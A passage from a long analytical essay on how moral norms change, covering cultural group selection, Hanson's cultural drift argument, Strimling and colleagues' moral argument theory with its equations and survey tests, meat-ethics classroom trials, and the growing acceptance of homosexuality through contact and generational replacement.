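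Some of those customs may not help the societies that have them. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) used a model to show that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. Suppose a village of 100 people has a useless rule that takes each of them 5 units of effort a year to follow. Anyone who breaks it is fined the equivalent of 20 units. That is enough to make people obey, but punishing a neighbour is unpleasant, and each villager would rather leave it to someone else. In the model, villagers also punish anyone who fails to punish. Once nearly everyone does this, a villager loses by breaking the rule or by ignoring those who break it. Few people break it, so enforcement takes almost no effort. The village wastes 500 units a year, and no single villager can gain by stopping.

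These numbers are invented, but the argument works for any rule, as long as breaking it leaves people worse off than following it. The rule could be to share meat, wear a certain hat or cut girls' genitals. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives female genital cutting as an example of a harmful practice that punishment can keep in place.

The weak point is the assumption that people punish those who don't punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this questionable for real people, and suggests that Boyd and Richerson assumed it because they were sceptical of their own earlier result, in which a fair amount of cooperation survived without such punishment. If people rarely punish those who don't punish, fewer harmful rules will be stable. But practices such as genital cutting last a long time, and it is hard to explain why without pressure from neighbours.

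If punishment can hold almost any norm in place, competition between groups may decide which norms last. Villages that share meat might survive a drought that wipes out villages that only enforce hat-wearing. This is the most hopeful version of group selection, since it favours rules that help people cooperate. But it favours cooperation within the group, not rules that protect outsiders or members whose suffering makes the group stronger.

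Human sacrifice is an extreme case. *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (Watts et al., 2016) tested the theory that it helped rulers stay in power. The study covered 93 traditional Austronesian societies, from tiny egalitarian communities to the kingdoms of Hawaii, and found evidence of sacrifice in 40. Sacrifice was more common where rank was more rigid, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Did human sacrifice create social stratification?* reports, appearing in 67 per cent of highly stratified societies, 37 per cent of moderately stratified ones and 25 per cent of egalitarian ones.

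Those percentages could mean that sacrifice supported hierarchy, or only that already powerful chiefs could get away with killing people. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers placed the societies on a family tree and worked out the likely order of events on each branch. They found that societies with sacrifice were more likely to become highly stratified and less likely to return to equality. In *The Dark Side of Religion*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, Joseph Watts says that elites used sacrifice to make people afraid of them, punish those who broke taboos and demoralise the underclass.

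The study inferred the order of events, and a different tree or a few different classifications might change the result. Five of the 20 egalitarian societies also had sacrifice, so the practice didn't always lead to hierarchy. The study doesn't show that societies with sacrifice outlasted those without it, but it does suggest that an atrocity can persist because it is useful to the people in charge. Critics of Singh's theory had this in mind when they asked about power.

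### How slowly groups replace one another

Group selection by extinction is also slow. With Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson later used extinction rates among groups in New Guinea to estimate that a single beneficial custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. The example with the 10 per cent advantage gives a similar answer. The ratio of societies with the custom to those without it is multiplied by 1.1 each generation, so the custom takes about 46 generations to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of societies, or about 1,150 years at 25 years per generation. Most customs probably affect survival by much less than 10 per cent, and would take longer.

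The extinction of groups is therefore too slow to explain most of the moral changes of the past two centuries, and certainly too slow to explain what happened in Canada between 2000 and 2020. Migration and imitation are faster. But people who imitate a successful neighbouring group have to decide which of its customs made it successful, and they may be wrong. Singh thinks this sort of imitation is a form of subjective selection, in which people keep what seems useful to them.

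Selection between groups also requires the groups to differ. If belief in witches appeals to people everywhere, every society will have it, and the covariance in the Price equation will be zero however much harm the belief does. A society that lost the belief might prosper and still pick it up again from its neighbours.

### Chance and the number of cultures

A custom can also spread by luck. Suppose there are N cultures, and each culture in the next generation copies its custom from a culture picked at random in the present one. If the share with the custom is now p, the number that have it in the next generation varies like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The variance of the new share is p × (1 − p) / N, and the typical chance change is the square root of that. When half of all cultures have the custom, the typical change is 5 percentage points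 for 100 cultures and half a point for 10,000.

Drift can eliminate a useful custom if there are few cultures. The custom in the table starts in half of all cultures and gives a 1 per cent advantage in each generation. The last column shows the chance that it eventually replaces its rival everywhere, calculated with a standard approximation from population genetics.

| Independent cultures | Typical chance change per generation | Chance that the better-surviving custom wins |
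|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 52% |
| 100 | 5 points | 73% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | over 99.9% |

With ten cultures, the outcome is nearly a coin toss, but with a thousand, even a slight advantage is almost always enough to prevail, given enough time. The cultures have to be independent, so the number of people doesn't matter much. A few thousand isolated villages count as a few thousand cultures, while a billion people who all follow the same fashions count as one.

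Drift changes customs at random. If a society's customs already suit its circumstances, a random change is more likely to make them worse, just as a random change to a good recipe usually spoils it. To prevent an overall decline, selection has to remove harmful changes at least as fast as drift produces them.

### Hanson's warning

Robin Hanson thinks cultural selection can no longer keep up with changing circumstances. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan, he describes cultures as a cloud of points following a moving target, which is the set of customs that let a culture survive and grow in its present circumstances. The cloud will keep up if there are many points, those that miss the target die off quickly, the target moves slowly, and the points don't wander much by themselves. Hanson thinks all four conditions held in 1700 and have all since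 got worse.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One or two hundred nations, with a shared elite culture |
| Fate of a culture that does badly | War, famine or disease weakens it and its neighbours absorb it | It rarely dies, though low fertility may shrink it over centuries |
| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | Under 20 years |
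| Attitude to change | People try to live as their parents did | People admire activists who change the culture |

A fall from 200,000 independent cultures to 150 would raise the typical random change per generation from about 0.1 to about 4 percentage points. But Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than geneticists do, to mean any cultural change not guided by pressure to survive and grow, including change that campaigners cause deliberately.

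Hanson thinks business and technology still improve quickly, because one firm can try a new tool or way of working and others can copy it. He sees a problem with norms that a whole society has to share, such as laws on marriage or organ donation, because a single village can't try out a different law. He compares these norms to the features that all members of a species share, which can change only as whole species flourish or die out. He argues that this kind of selection has mattered more than selection within species, since more of today's life descends from ancestors in fragmented habitats such as reefs and rainforests, which hold many small species. When Ivan asked how much more, Hanson called the difference substantial but had no figure to hand.

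Hanson's main evidence that something has gone wrong is falling fertility. He noticed that roughly half a dozen cultural trends were reducing births, and wondered why so many had the same effect. In standard models of economic growth, new ideas come from people, so a shrinking population eventually stops innovating. Hanson expects innovation to stop in 50 to 100 years and civilisation to decline, until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), have repopulated the world. If a group of 400,000 doubled every twenty years, the rate he gives, it would pass 400 million in two centuries.

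The interviewer's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, accepts much of this but finds the part about innovation weakest. Charles Jones, the economist whose growth model Hanson relies on, says his results are not a forecast. Boyd thinks universities, laboratories and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend less on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but he doubts it will come in time. The essay calls this doubt pessimistic given recent progress, but adds that AI wouldn't cure the drift in values and might make it worse.

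The loss of variety is also less clear than Hanson suggests, because Jackson and Medvedev found that countries have diverged. Hanson could answer that national averages don't show what elites think, and that even if nations differ greatly, there are far fewer of them than the hundreds of thousands of villages that once had their own cultures. Both points are fair, but if a world monoculture were forming quickly, the surveys should show more sign of it.

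### Is it really drift?

Trends that all reduce fertility don't look like chance. If six trends were independent and each was as likely to raise births as to lower them, the probability that all six would lower them would be 1 in 64. Like the issues on Huemer's list, the trends may stem from only a couple of attitudes, which would make the coincidence less striking. But births have fallen in countries with very different religions and governments, which suggests a common cause.

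There are many possible causes. Contraception gave parents less reason to insist on chastity, and wealth gave people more to enjoy besides family life. Competition for status may matter too. Someone who spends their twenties studying and has one child instead of four may gain status and attract imitators, even if their society shrinks as a result. In that case selection still operates, but it does so between people within a culture and works against what would help the culture last.

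The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If values are drifting at random, more separate cultures would help, because some would drift in a useful direction and grow. If wealth is pushing all cultures the same way, adding more rich cultures would mostly produce more cultures with low birth rates. Only groups that avoided wealth or somehow resisted its influence would be different. The Amish and the Haredim seem to resist it, which is evidence that selection still has some variety to act on.

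These groups may not take over, because their customs can spread only if their children stay. The Amish growth rate that Hanson cites already allows for people who leave, so the projection fails only if more people leave or the birth rate drops. Either could happen over two centuries. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* mentions a claim that about 10 per cent of Americans descend from the Puritans of the Mayflower, and very few of those descendants live as Puritans.

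### Would adaptive values be better values?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk Hanson gave in 2024, asks why it would be a failure of cultural evolution if the Amish came to make up most of the world's population. Selection is supposed to replace cultures that have few children with cultures that have many. Hanson asks his audience to look at culture from outside, but he fears a less liberal world, less innovation and the loss of much that our civilisation has made. Those are the concerns of people inside a liberal, inventive culture. The response suggests that he could drop the evolutionary theory and simply say that illiberal groups are growing and that this is bad.

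Hanson's reply to this kind of objection is that people whose lineage dies out can't achieve any of their long-term goals for it. That is a good reason to care whether a culture can last, but it gives us little reason to think that the customs that last best are the best customs. Hanson thinks selection worked well in the world of 1700, when slavery and serfdom were widespread. It worked then because war, famine and disease destroyed the communities that got things wrong, so bringing that pressure back would mean letting people starve for their neighbours' mistakes.

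People can pass on values by persuading others as well as by having children. In many countries, people gave up slavery without slaveholding families dying out, because the families' descendants and neighbours changed their minds. Even people with few children can keep a value going for centuries if they keep winning converts, as celibate monastic orders have done. Hanson's argument therefore also depends on future converts being too few to make up for low birth rates.

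### Correction without extinction

Cultures can correct their mistakes without dying out. Handwashing failed to spread for centuries because people couldn't easily see that it worked. Doctors eventually established its value by comparing death rates and studying germs, and hospitals adopted it. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) also allow for this kind of correction in *Cultural Evolution*. In their theory, migration and social change repeatedly left people with customs that no longer suited their surroundings. These customs changed partly through selection, but also because people copied others and adapted what they passed on to their children.

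Hanson would like people to correct cultural drift deliberately, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift* argues that almost no way of doing so is likely to work. Small experimental communities lose their children to the mainstream unless they isolate themselves, and most people dislike groups that do. National laws leave little room for local differences. Governments that tried to engineer a fitter culture often failed, sometimes with terrifying results. Hanson's own suggestions include changing the law so that foundations could reinvest their money for centuries, which he thinks would create a financial incentive to plan for the distant future. Several of these obstacles are laws and attitudes that people have changed before, so the paper may be too pessimistic.

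Knowing what to correct is harder. A government that wants more births can count them and learn within a few years whether a policy is working. A society that worries it has become too harsh or too lenient towards criminals can count crimes and prisoners, but it still has to decide how much a prisoner's suffering matters, and it has to use the values it is trying to check.

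## Moral argument as a cause of opinion change

If argument changes moral opinion, and better arguments tend to win, history could improve a society's values without anyone steering it. The moral argument theory developed by Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and their colleagues explains how argument might change opinion across a whole society. It predicts which opinions will spread and how fast, but it doesn't establish that those opinions are right.

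### Why one side gains

The theory borrows from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral arguments by the concerns they appeal to. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses six of these concerns. Arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, such as "That would be cruel", are individualizing because they concern what happens to individuals. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity, such as "God would not approve", are binding because they concern the group's bonds and ideals.

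In surveys, nearly everyone says that individualizing concerns matter to them. In the theory, moral conservatives are people who give binding concerns about the same weight, and moral liberals are people who give them much less. Real people fall anywhere between the two, but the theory uses only two types to keep the mathematics simple.

Each side of an issue can credibly use only certain arguments. Supporters of same-sex marriage mostly argue from fairness and liberty, which can persuade anyone, while opponents mostly argue from purity and authority, which can persuade only conservatives. Supporters therefore have an argument advantage, which is the degree to which individualizing arguments, such as those from fairness and liberty, support one side better than the other.

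Liberals who hear both sides tend to move towards the side with the advantage. Conservatives find both sides equally persuasive, so if opinion starts out evenly divided, they switch in both directions at the same rate. But as liberals change their minds, conservatives hear the advantaged opinion defended more often and begin to adopt it too. This doesn't require anyone to adopt new values or invent a new argument. Most opinions can even come from something other than argument, as long as arguments sometimes change minds and nothing else consistently pushes the other way.

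*Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2015) contains an early mathematical version. In the current version, each person has a small probability, d, at each step of hearing an argument for the opinion of someone picked at random. If that opinion differs from their own, they switch to it with probability s. Liberals who already hold the advantaged opinion switch with a lower probability, (1 − a) × s, where a is the size of the argument advantage and is above 0 and at most 1.

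Let q be the share of liberals in the population. At step t, lₜ is the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion and cₜ is the share of conservatives who hold it. The share of the whole population who hold it is then pₜ = q × lₜ + (1 − q) × cₜ, and opinion changes as follows:

lₜ₊₁ − lₜ = d × s × [(1 − lₜ) × pₜ − (1 − a) × lₜ × (1 − pₜ)]

cₜ₊₁ − cₜ = d × s × q × (lₜ − cₜ)

In the equation for liberals, (1 − lₜ) × pₜ covers people who lack the advantaged opinion and hear from someone who holds it. The other term subtracts those who hold it and give it up. Conservatives gain and lose the opinion in the same way, but without the factor (1 − a). Most of the terms then cancel, leaving a steady pull towards the liberals that is stronger when liberals are more numerous or further ahead.

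Suppose half the population is liberal, half of liberals and half of conservatives hold the advantaged opinion, a is 0.5 and d × s is 0.1. In the first step, the share of liberals who hold it rises by 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points. The share of conservatives doesn't change because lₜ − cₜ is zero. In the next step, the gap between the groups is 0.0125, so the conservative share rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.0125, or about 0.06 percentage points.

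| Steps | Support among liberals | Support among conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51.25% | 50% |
| 2 | 52.45% | 50.06% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 68.7% | 57.3% |

A smaller advantage would slow this process but not change its outcome. In the model, everyone eventually adopts the advantaged opinion if there are any liberals and anyone holds that opinion at the start.

### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

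The researchers first tested the theory extensively on American polls, in a study published in 2019. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that argument advantage explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed on 74 issues over 44 years. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling contrasts same-sex marriage, where opinion moved quickly, with euthanasia, where both sides have powerful arguments and opinion moved more slowly.

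The 2025 study applied the theory to 94 societies, using two sets of international surveys that have repeated many of their moral questions since the 1980s: the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, and the International Social Survey Programme. To measure argument advantage, Strimling and colleagues recruited 628 people in the United States and 337 in Greece. Participants answered a moral question and then rated how well arguments could support each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. An opinion's advantage is the average rating of the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for it, minus their average rating for the opposite opinion. American and Greek scores were nearly identical, as were those of men and women and of younger and older people.

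The researchers measured change in an opinion by its odds, the share of people who hold it divided by the share who don't. If the odds double in a decade, an opinion held by 50 per cent of people at the start is held by 67 per cent at the end.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Odds multiplied per decade by |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 1.90 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 1.43 |
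| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 1.70 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 0.68 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Parents can be justified in beating their children | −0.28 | 1.15 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | 0.78 |

Before collecting the ratings, the team registered its prediction that opinions with a larger argument advantage would gain more support. The correlation was 0.87 across ten issues from the World Values Survey and 0.54 across 15 from the other programme, though the plausible range for the second figure was 0.04 to 0.83. An unregistered analysis of all 33 issues gave a correlation of 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation. For binding arguments the correlation was −0.65, meaning that opinions people could best defend by appealing to loyalty, authority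 and purity tended to lose support.

The choice of which opinion to score on each issue was arbitrary, so the researchers entered both, with opposite signs. The correlations therefore depend on how well the theory predicted the direction of change as well as its relative speed. Opinion moved in the predicted direction on 19 of the 33 issues and the opposite way on 11, while the other three had no advantage or no measurable change. The theory did much better where the advantage was large. Opinion moved as predicted on 13 of the 16 issues where the advantage was at least 0.3 in either direction.

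But 11 of those 13 concern sex, marriage or gender roles, and two subjects, homosexuality and premarital sex, appear twice because both surveys asked about them. Some other cause of sexual liberalisation, such as wealth, could produce much of the same pattern. Strimling and colleagues reply that no rival theory has yet predicted how fast opinion will change on each issue.

The theory also predicts that opinion will change faster in societies with more liberals. The researchers had no count of liberals, so they used questionnaires from 48 societies to measure how much more people relied on individualizing concerns than on binding ones. Argument advantage had a stronger effect where that difference was larger. This is one way countries' opinions could grow further apart even while moving in the same direction.

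### Where the predictions fail

The theory's prediction failed most clearly on immigrants' rights. Raters thought individualizing arguments strongly favoured giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, so the theory predicted a clear rise in agreement. Instead, the odds of agreeing fell by about a fifth per decade, though in the smaller set of countries that the team had registered in advance, the fall was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

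Strimling and colleagues suggest that the number of immigrants grew and people worried about the economic consequences, which the theory leaves out. This is plausible, but it also shows how much the theory depends on circumstances staying the same. Another possibility is that people rarely hear the moral case for immigration. Simonsen (2024), in *Are pro-immigrant messages ineffective?*, notes that earlier research had found anti-immigrant messages more persuasive, but in an experiment in Denmark, moral rhetoric made pro-immigrant messages equally effective. The theory, however, requires pro-immigrant messages to be more effective than anti-immigrant ones.

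Acceptance of parents beating their children is harder to explain. The odds of accepting it rose by 15 per cent per decade across 35 countries, although raters thought individualizing arguments counted against it. The number of immigrants can't explain the rise, and it is hard to think of a change in circumstances that would make beating a child less harmful.

Recent opinion in the United States poses another problem for the theory. Same-sex relationships have the largest argument advantage of anything in the study, yet Republican support for same-sex marriage has dropped sharply since 2022 while Democratic support has held steady. In the model, conservatives can only move towards liberals or, if they stop talking to them altogether, stay where they are. Some people may have changed party, which would alter the figures without anyone changing their mind about marriage. Otherwise, something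 outside the theory must have caused the fall.

### A forecast made in advance

People may rate an opinion as better justified because it has been gaining support. If so, argument advantage would be an effect of the trend it is supposed to explain. A forecast helps to rule this out, because raters can't respond to changes that haven't happened yet.

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published forecasts for 102 opinions, using polls up to 2018 and ratings of the arguments. The next American survey, in 2021, covered 60 of these opinions. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68 per cent of the 60, compared with 60 per cent for forecasts that continued past trends.

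The theory's forecast had a typical error of about 5.4 percentage points, against 5.7 for a forecast of no change. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the forecast that continued past trends had the same typical error as the theory's. Some of the error came from events, including the protests after the police killing of George Floyd and the mob attack on the Capitol. The survey also switched from in-person interviews to online questionnaires, and its response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. When the researchers left out 14 questions related to race, policing and extremist speech, the share of directions the theory predicted correctly rose to 76 per cent and its forecast beat both alternatives. They hadn't planned that analysis in advance, and a forecaster can't know beforehand which questions to leave out.

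The theory does better over longer periods. In a test using polls up to 2010, its predictions of opinion in 2018 had a typical error of about 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change. We would expect this if arguments push opinion steadily while events push it in different directions and partly cancel out. The test wasn't a true forecast, though, because the researchers already had the 2018 results.

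### Do these arguments persuade individuals?

A theory could predict trends in polls and still be wrong about why people change their minds. Jansson and Strimling tested the mechanism directly in a 2018 online experiment with Americans. Participants rated their agreement with nine positions on a scale from −100 to 100, then rated them again about a week later. One group saw no arguments, another read a short binding argument for each position, and a third read individualizing ones. The analysis covered 375 people who completed both surveys and passed the attention checks.

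| What participants read | Average change among liberals | Average change among conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| Binding arguments | −5.5 | +4.5 |
| Individualizing arguments | +5.6 | +5.7 |

Liberals and conservatives both responded to individualizing arguments, ending about nine points above people who read no argument, but only conservatives responded to binding ones. For banning pornography, the individualizing argument was that the industry exploits women, and the binding argument was that pornography is indecent. The other positions included maintaining military funding and legalising same-sex marriage, so participants weren't simply moving towards liberal policies.

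A few points on a 200-point scale is a small change, but the participants had read only a few sentences. The bigger uncertainty is whether the change lasted, because participants gave their ratings immediately after reading. If most had returned to their old opinions a week later, we could learn little from the experiment about changes that take decades.

Moral opinions may also be unusually hard to change. Luttrell and Togans (2021) review evidence that people who see an attitude as a matter of morality are less likely to change it in response to arguments or group pressure. In the model, this would mean a lower s, so opinion would move more slowly but in the same direction, unless moral conviction made liberals and conservatives resist different arguments.

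Evidence from everyday discussion is consistent with the theory but weaker. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) used two American surveys with about 22,000 respondents in all. Liberals who often discussed politics held more liberal opinions than liberals who seldom did, especially on issues with a large argument advantage. Conservatives' opinions differed little with how often they discussed politics. But people with strong opinions may enjoy discussing them more, so we can't tell from this pattern whether discussion changed anyone's mind.

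Strimling told Nautilus that effective arguments aren't enough unless people are discussing the question. In a country where people can't safely defend an unpopular opinion, d may be close to zero for that issue, so even a large argument advantage would have almost no effect.

### Harm arguments that come after the conclusion

People often appeal to harm to defend views they hold for other reasons. *The strategic use of harm-based moral arguments* (Morgenroth, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies of 3,431 Americans, focusing on abortion and the decriminalisation of sex work. Supporters and opponents of decriminalisation both said harm was very important to their position, but how much someone cared about harm in general didn't predict their side. Concern for fairness predicted support, and concern for purity predicted opposition. The pattern was the same for abortion. Kara-Yakoubian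 (2025) describes the results study by study in *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance*.

The researchers then told participants that decriminalising sex work would either increase or reduce harm. Opponents of decriminalisation rated harm as highly important when the claim supported their position, but played it down and stressed other concerns when it didn't. Republicans and Democrats also agreed that harm arguments would work best on their political opponents.

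Arguments from liberty are just as flexible. In *Democrats' and Republicans' Support for Women's and Men's Bodily Autonomy*, Morgenroth, Schwab-Reese and Hartley found that Democrats and Republicans valued liberty equally but differed starkly in their support for bodily autonomy.

This doesn't refute moral argument theory, which depends on what persuades listeners. A politician can persuade people with an argument without believing it. If everyone knows that harm arguments work best on opponents, that even supports the theory's claim that such arguments appeal to both sides.

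The theory treats each side's arguments as fixed, but if people choose arguments strategically, the losing side has good reason to stop talking about purity and start talking about harm. Someone who objects to pornography as indecent can learn to say that it exploits women. If listeners find the new argument much more convincing than the old one, a falls towards zero and opinion stops moving. The similar scores from older and younger raters suggest that this doesn't happen quickly, but researchers haven't measured argument advantages repeatedly over several decades.

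### From opinion to conduct

A change of opinion does little good for animals or other people unless conduct changes too. The best test of whether ethical argument changes conduct comes from university canteens. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) had students in three introductory philosophy courses read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discuss it in class for up to 50 minutes. About half the classes also watched a film with factory-farm footage.

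The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 per cent before the class to 54 per cent afterwards. Canteen records existed for only 113 students, but among them the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent. That share barely changed among 226 students who hadn't taken the courses. It also fell among students who took the class but hadn't seen the film, from 30 to 25 per cent, though that result only just reached statistical significance.

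Whether students agreed with the argument was only loosely related to whether they acted on it. Students who thought eating meat was unethical bought it in 20 per cent of their purchases, compared with 26 per cent for those who didn't. Earlier research by Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust compared professional ethicists with other professors on measures such as donating to charity and answering students' emails. The ethicists behaved no better, despite years of studying moral arguments.

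The effects may not last either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar trial in economics classes, where a lecture on the climate and health effects of meat cut the share of meals with meat from about 58 to 54 per cent. By the end of the academic year, the share had returned to roughly its old level. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* reports two later trials in which short videos also reduced meat eating, but these had only 39 and 102 participants.

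The title of a meta-analysis of such trials describes reducing meat consumption as "an unsolved problem". Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, commissioned two expert evaluations of it. Both evaluators were critical overall and asked for a more systematic approach, among other things. The dispute is partly about method, but none of these trials shows that argument alone produced a large and lasting change in what people eat. When people have to give up something they enjoy, changing their behavior may take laws, prices or social pressure as well as a persuasive argument.

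### What the process favours

If moral argument theory is right about the past two centuries, the process would meet one of two conditions for being reliable, because it leads to the same result whether 5 or 95 per cent of people hold the advantaged opinion at the start. The other condition is that the result is good, which depends on whether harm, fairness and liberty are the right standards. The model does not address that question.

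The model would work just as well with different moral standards. If half the people in a society cared only about purity and authority, while the rest cared equally about those and about harm, fairness and liberty, the same equations would predict that everyone moves towards whatever purity and authority supported. Eriksson and Strimling describe the general rule as movement towards the values of the group with narrower values. Opinion moves towards liberal positions in the model because liberals reject some kinds of argument that conservatives accept, which isn't evidence that liberals are right to reject them.

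A defender of the process could reply that concern for harm, fairness and liberty isn't peculiar to one group. In every society with data, people relied more on individualizing concerns than on binding ones. Opinions that win on individualizing grounds win for reasons that almost everyone accepts, which comes close to Kitcher's standard of rules that all those affected could agree to. This counts in favour of the process, but Kitcher's ideal conversation requires mutual sympathy, and a liberal who dismisses every appeal to loyalty hasn't shown that loyalty doesn't matter. Duties to the dead rest largely on loyalty and reverence, so on this theory we would expect them to fade whether or not we ought to keep them.

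The process also depends on the kind of argument people use, not on whether the argument is sound. "She will kill your child with a curse" is an argument from harm, and it could persuade almost anyone in a village that believes in witches. Better factual knowledge would stop that argument from working, but the model has no term for knowledge.

Some harms go unrecognised. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* assumes that every moral policy issue involves harm, fairness or liberty, so an individualizing argument is always available. But people have to notice a harm before they can argue from it. *Moral content is varied* makes the related point that when psychologists define morality in terms of harm, the wider they make the definition, the more it depends on what the person judging perceives.

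Suppose a society bans a painful way of killing fish, though nobody there thinks that fish feel pain. Raters would say that harm arguments don't apply, but they would still recognise the fishermen's liberty to work as they choose, so the fishermen would have the argument advantage. The law would lose support over time, and faster in a society with more liberals. Fish can't argue for themselves, so this trend would reverse only if people came to believe, through research or close observation, that fish suffer.

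## Personal contact and new generations: the acceptance of homosexuality

People can change their moral views without hearing a better argument. Someone who thinks homosexuality is wrong may reconsider after learning that their brother is gay. A society's average view can also change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them.

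American opinion on homosexuality is a good case for measuring the effects of personal contact and new generations, because it changed a great deal while pollsters kept asking the same questions. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) compared 483 attitudes that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, had tracked for at least ten years. Half of them moved by less than about 5.5 percentage points. Support for same-sex marriage moved the most, rising from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016.

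### Changed minds and new generations

Most surveys question a new sample each time, so they can't show whether any particular person changed their mind. But they can show how support changed among people born in the same year. If support among Americans born in 1950 was 30 per cent in 2000 and 46 per cent in 2020, many of them must have changed their minds, since deaths and immigration would rarely make that much difference.

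The usual method fits a line that predicts support from a person's birth year and the survey year. Suppose it shows that support rises by 0.8 points a year among people born in the same year, and that people born a year later are 0.5 points more supportive in any one survey. Over 20 years, changed minds add 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. If the average adult's birth year moves 15 years later in that time, generational replacement adds 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points. Support rises by 23.5 points in total, about two-thirds of it from changed minds.

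*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) does this for the share of Americans who say that sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all". That share rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018.

| Period | Points from changed minds | Points from replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
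| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Americans' acceptance of homosexuality seemed almost unchanged before 1991 because individuals were becoming less accepting while more accepting generations replaced older ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Then people of all ages started becoming more accepting. Rosenfeld reports that the share of Americans calling gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4 per cent in 1991 to 66.1 per cent in 1993. Far too few people die in two years for generational replacement to explain that drop.

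The method can't fully separate the effects of growing older from those of living through particular years. The replacement figures also include changes in Americans' education, religious attendance, political views and similar characteristics. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for these, the contribution of replacement over the whole period fell by 46 per cent.

### How settled adult opinions are

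Changes of mind on this scale are unusual. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses panels from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart. Someone who gives a new answer at the second interview may have changed their mind, or may just have misread the question. The third interview helps to tell these two cases apart. People who changed their minds should mostly keep the new answer. But if people have settled views and occasionally give an answer that doesn't match them, the mismatched answer is as likely to be the first as the second, so only about half of those whose answers changed should keep the new one.

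For example, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether abortion should be legal after rape. If nobody had really changed their mind, we would expect about 129 of them to keep the new answer, but 147 kept it. The difference of 18 people is less than 1 per cent of the sample.

Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 attitudes and habits. About 40 per cent showed no sign of lasting change, and no more than 5 per cent of the sample changed lastingly on any of them. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They found that a model of settled views fitted 71 per cent of 536 sets of answers better than a model of lasting change, which was the better fit for 16 per cent.

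In the 2020 study, all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Support for legalising marijuana had also risen quickly since the late 1980s, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs that individuals were changing their minds about it, and they attribute the recent rise mostly to generational replacement. However, their method looks for people who moved relative to others, so it would miss a shift that moved everyone by the same amount.

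Four years is also a short time to observe someone changing their mind. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer panel studies that people's attitudes do change after major life events. Learning that one's child is gay could well be such an event.

### Coming out

According to contact theory, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954, people become less prejudiced against a group when they deal with its members as equals and the authorities support this. People often got to know a gay person before learning that the person was gay. Suppose a woman has worked beside a man for five years and likes him, and he then tells her he is gay. What she has heard about gay people doesn't fit what she knows of him, and she has much better evidence about him. If she takes the news well, the next gay colleague has less to fear in telling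 her. Disclosure can therefore speed up as more people come out.

In *Newsweek* polls that Rosenfeld analysed, the share of Americans who said they had a gay friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6 per cent in 1985 to 67 per cent in 2008. People who had one were much more likely to support same-sex marriage. After adjusting for age, party, region and other differences, someone with a 35 per cent chance of supporting it without a gay friend or acquaintance would have a 53 per cent chance with one. But gay people tend to come out to those they expect to be kind, and people of the same age, party and region may still differ a lot in kindness, so contact may not explain the whole gap.

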